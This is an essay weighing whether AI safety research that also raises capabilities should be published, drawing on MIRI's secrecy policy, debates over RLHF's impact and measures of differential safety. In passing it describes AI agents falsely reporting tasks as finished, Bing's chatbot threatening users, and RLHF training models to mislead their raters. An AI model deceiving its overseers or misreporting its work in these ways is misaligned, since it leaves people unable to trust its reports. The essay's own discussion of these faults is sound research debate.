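Some effective altruists defend owning AI shares as "mission hedging". If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will rise, and their owners will have more to give to safety work when it most needs funding. This makes sense only if they give the money away. Coxon kept OpenAI shares that he called "blood money" at Stanford in November. He said then that he liked money, and a few days later promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. An investor who means to hedge should make that promise before buying, when keeping the gains is less tempting.

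## Safety research that could also raise capabilities

The safety researcher at the non-profit has no job or shares at a frontier AI company, but anyone at those companies can read his papers. Suppose he finds a way to train an AI agent to report when it has lost track of a task, instead of falsely reporting that it has finished. People could then trust the agent's reports more. The agent would also complete more tasks, because it would try again, and companies could charge more for it.

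A safety researcher whose result could also raise capabilities may be tempted to keep it secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made secrecy its normal practice, while a team at OpenAI published a safety method that became central to commercial chatbots. People who worry about AI have criticised both decisions.

### MIRI stops publishing

Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected the release to improve safety. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights that produces today's models) that people could understand and steer.

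Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain the danger. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the largest possible error in a calculation. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so MIRI could safely publish an insight like that. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but machine learning grew out of it. It might take years for people to find the uses of an insight of that kind, and Soares couldn't tell beforehand which kind MIRI would find. He thought the worry mattered less if very powerful AI was close, because new theory would then have little time to influence it.

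He also expected secrecy to help people think. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't worked out, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and judge its safety later. Soares expected the policy to make recruiting and fundraising harder, and to reduce both feedback from outsiders and help for other safety researchers. He thought these drawbacks would be substantial but that the research would still go faster overall.

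### What secrecy cost

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the secret project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the theory was wrong, the subject was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly. Outsiders could hardly help determine which, since they hadn't seen the work. Money had been less of a problem than he feared. Donors gave more than $6 million that year, and MIRI skipped its formal winter fundraiser.

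*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes what it was like to work under the restrictions. Kwa, who defended guilt-free chatbot use on LessWrong, spent a year from September 2022 in a small team that Soares mentored. Members could share their own ideas outside the team but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the team was meant to absorb his way of thinking, they could hardly tell which ideas were their own. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it came from, and this discouraged them from sharing at all.

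Soares also kept most of his detailed thinking from the team because it was close to capability insights. When Kwa later discussed the project with an outside researcher, he heard objections that would have made him leave earlier. Kwa concluded that MIRI had been "overly cautious", with too little evidence that its ideas would spread through the safety community to OpenAI. He also attributes the project's limited output to the team's inexperience, a lack of concrete problems, and a schedule on which they talked to Soares only one week in six.

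The 2023 LessWrong post *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* quotes Kwa's verdict and argues that MIRI's caution had spread. According to the post, safety researchers were avoiding topics and withholding results, which made their work worse and cut them off from the people building AI. Its best point is that nobody can work out how to align a general intelligence without learning something about how to build one. Researchers who avoid anything useful to capability work may therefore rule out every approach to alignment that could succeed.

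Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, replied that people should decide case by case. If an idea is true and anyone building general AI is bound to discover it, he keeps it to himself until someone else publishes it. He also waits until then to publicly discuss research that depends on it. He finds these decisions stressful and doesn't expect to ever know whether he made the right ones.

MIRI has since made policy and communications its main focus.

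### Training on people's ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model until the second scores its answers highly. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends his work on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He expected aligning stronger systems to depend on human judgement, and he wanted a simple version working so that people could see where it failed and improve on it. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people's ratings from the start instead of simulated ones.

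ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, came out in November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users two months later. Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but that he sped it up by only a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% would be about four days. He thinks OpenAI could have built a similar product by training a model to imitate good conversations, and that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once there was money in it. He also thinks that keeping AI less useful partly backfires, because people underestimate it for longer and then increase their investment more suddenly.

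Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and attributed at least half of that to RLHF. By the end of the exchange, Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

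Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened some of its users. Another participant guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the alternatives to RLHF were apparently not good enough to sell. Others suspected that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's figure, it sped up AI development by four to eight weeks. One of the invented cases for the subscription assumed that each year sooner adds a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. On that assumption, RLHF added 0.08 to 0.15 points by Habryka's estimate and about 0.01 by Christiano's estimate of four days. If the research also reduced the risk by 0.2 points, it did more good than harm on either estimate. This comparison leaves out another of Habryka's worries, that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into the race and that they would be less careful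 than the companies already in the lead.

The disagreement about the benefit is more important. Critics say that RLHF trains a model to look good to its raters, which can hide its faults and give people a false sense of security. If they are right, RLHF may have no benefit to offset the lost weeks. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF gives them realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

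In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argues that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was neutral, and if not, it was harmful. Christiano answers that doing something sooner matters even when it would happen eventually. That seems right, but the likelihood that others would have developed RLHF reduces the benefit of his work as well as the harm. A more compelling objection, in his view, is that he could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He had hoped to build on RLHF with techniques such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, but these needed models about 100 times larger than he expected.

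### Questions to ask before publishing

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside would have the researcher measure whether his method improves safety by more than its effect on capability would predict. They give the example of programs that recognise what a photograph shows. The better ones are usually also better at noticing pictures unlike their training data, which is useful for safety. But if that trend continued, even a program that recognised every photograph would score only about 88% on a standard measure of noticing unfamiliar ones. To do better, researchers have to improve safety separately. As a formula:

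extra safety = safety gain − (usual safety gain per point of capability × capability gain)

Suppose that across existing agents, each extra point on a test of ability comes with 0.4 points on a test of honest reporting. The researcher's method raises ability by 5 points and honesty by 6. From the ability gain alone, we would expect honesty to rise by 2 points, so the method added 4 points beyond the trend. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared safety tests with general capabilities across many models and found that scores on many of the tests closely follow capability. A company could therefore present ordinary capability progress as progress on safety.

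But a 4-point gain in honesty doesn't cancel a 5-point gain in ability, and the formula doesn't show how to weigh them. It also leaves out the sales a company gains by making its product safer. Hendrycks and Woodside think that effect is small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly, though RLHF may be an exception.

He should also ask whether others would find the method soon. If a company would discover it in six months, publishing it now brings both the harm and the benefit forward by at most six months. Companies look hardest for improvements that customers will pay for, so they are likely to find those without his help, but they may ignore a fault for years if it doesn't affect sales.

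It also matters who learns of the result. Soares wanted to be able to choose whether to tell the public, other closed safety groups, or groups with strong security. But a new training method usually reduces the danger only if the companies training frontier models adopt it, and those companies would also use it to build stronger products.

Finally, a delay is worth more when people use the time well. Christiano points out that little work on reducing AI risk was happening in any given week in 2018. Far more people work on it now, so a week's delay is probably worth more than it was then. But if others need the researcher's result for their safety work, holding it back wastes some of that time.

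### AI agents that do safety research

In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment, Claude agents searched for ways to train out faults such as deception. Similar agents could look for ways to make models more capable if someone scored their attempts on mathematics instead. The fixes could therefore pass Hendrycks and Woodside's test even if the system that found them would not.

The largest companies probably had little to learn from the system's design, since Anthropic, at least, was already using AI to speed up its own research. Smaller developers, some of which may be less careful, could learn more from it, but so could safety researchers at universities. An outside researcher who repeated the experiment could reasonably publish the fixes and tests immediately, and take longer over publishing anything that made the agents better at research in general.

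*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses the bolder idea of deliberately raising a particular capability because it might disproportionately help safety. The project would measure and improve how well language models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, as in philosophy. Better reasoning of this kind might ease Bowkis and colleagues' worry about automating safety research and help a company decide which capability experiments to run. Measuring the ability seems safer than improving it, although a good test gives developers a target.

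In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Soares asks people to stop deliberately advancing capabilities, but makes an exception for alignment researchers who occasionally advance them as a side effect they regret. This exception is close to the doctrine of double effect. The researcher with the more honest agent fits it fairly well, but people who set out to make models better reasoners fit it less well, even if they do it for safety.

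### Has holding back ever slowed anything down?

There is little evidence that researchers have slowed AI by giving up work that could raise capabilities. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a researcher recalls that whenever they gave up an ambitious capability project out of concern, someone else did it soon afterwards. This is only one person's experience, and the researcher knew of no thorough study. They also suspected that colleagues might dismiss the concern because they wanted to continue their work.

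Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's secrecy policy was useful because it would generate data about the consequences. The policy has generated some data about the drawbacks. But nobody can tell whether secrecy slowed anyone down, because MIRI's research largely failed and may have contained nothing that would have helped an AI company.

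In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Two researchers released their own version in August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

Nuclear physics is a better example of how secrecy can matter. In 1939 Leo Szilard failed to persuade a group in Paris to keep its work on chain reactions secret. The next year, Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists made their own measurements, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. They never got a reactor working, though historians disagree about how much Fermi's decision not to publish contributed. Secrecy could matter because few groups were doing the work and one of them made a mistake. Many more groups work on AI, and they can check most ideas by training a model.

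Christiano's guess also suggests that an ordinary researcher can delay AI very little. If he sped AI up by four days, a researcher with a hundredth of his effect would have sped it up by about an hour. Even at the lower of the invented rates used for the subscription, an hour comes to about 900 expected deaths, but a result that lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in nine million would offset those deaths.

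### Between publishing everything and stopping

A researcher can choose topics partly by how likely they are to raise capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend work on detecting unfamiliar inputs and on resisting inputs designed to fool a model, because progress on these has rarely improved general ability. Kwa suggests working openly until the results become impressive, and only then becoming more secretive. This avoids most of the drawbacks of secrecy while there is little to hide.

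If he delays a paper, he should set a date to reconsider, and do so sooner if someone else publishes the idea first. If he shares it with a few people, they should agree in writing which ideas are confidential, so that they don't end up like Kwa's team. At least one of them should be an outsider willing to say if the project is going badly.

For the more honest agent, he could also publish his test and the improvement in scores but leave out the code and training data. Other scientists would find the claim harder to check, and a company would still learn that the improvement is possible, which might lead it to look for the method.

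A long delay would probably achieve little in this case. Customers complain when an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task, so companies are already looking for a fix. He could publish the test now, ask two or three safety groups to check the method for problems, and publish the method a few months later. For his next project, he would do better to choose a fault that no customer has noticed.
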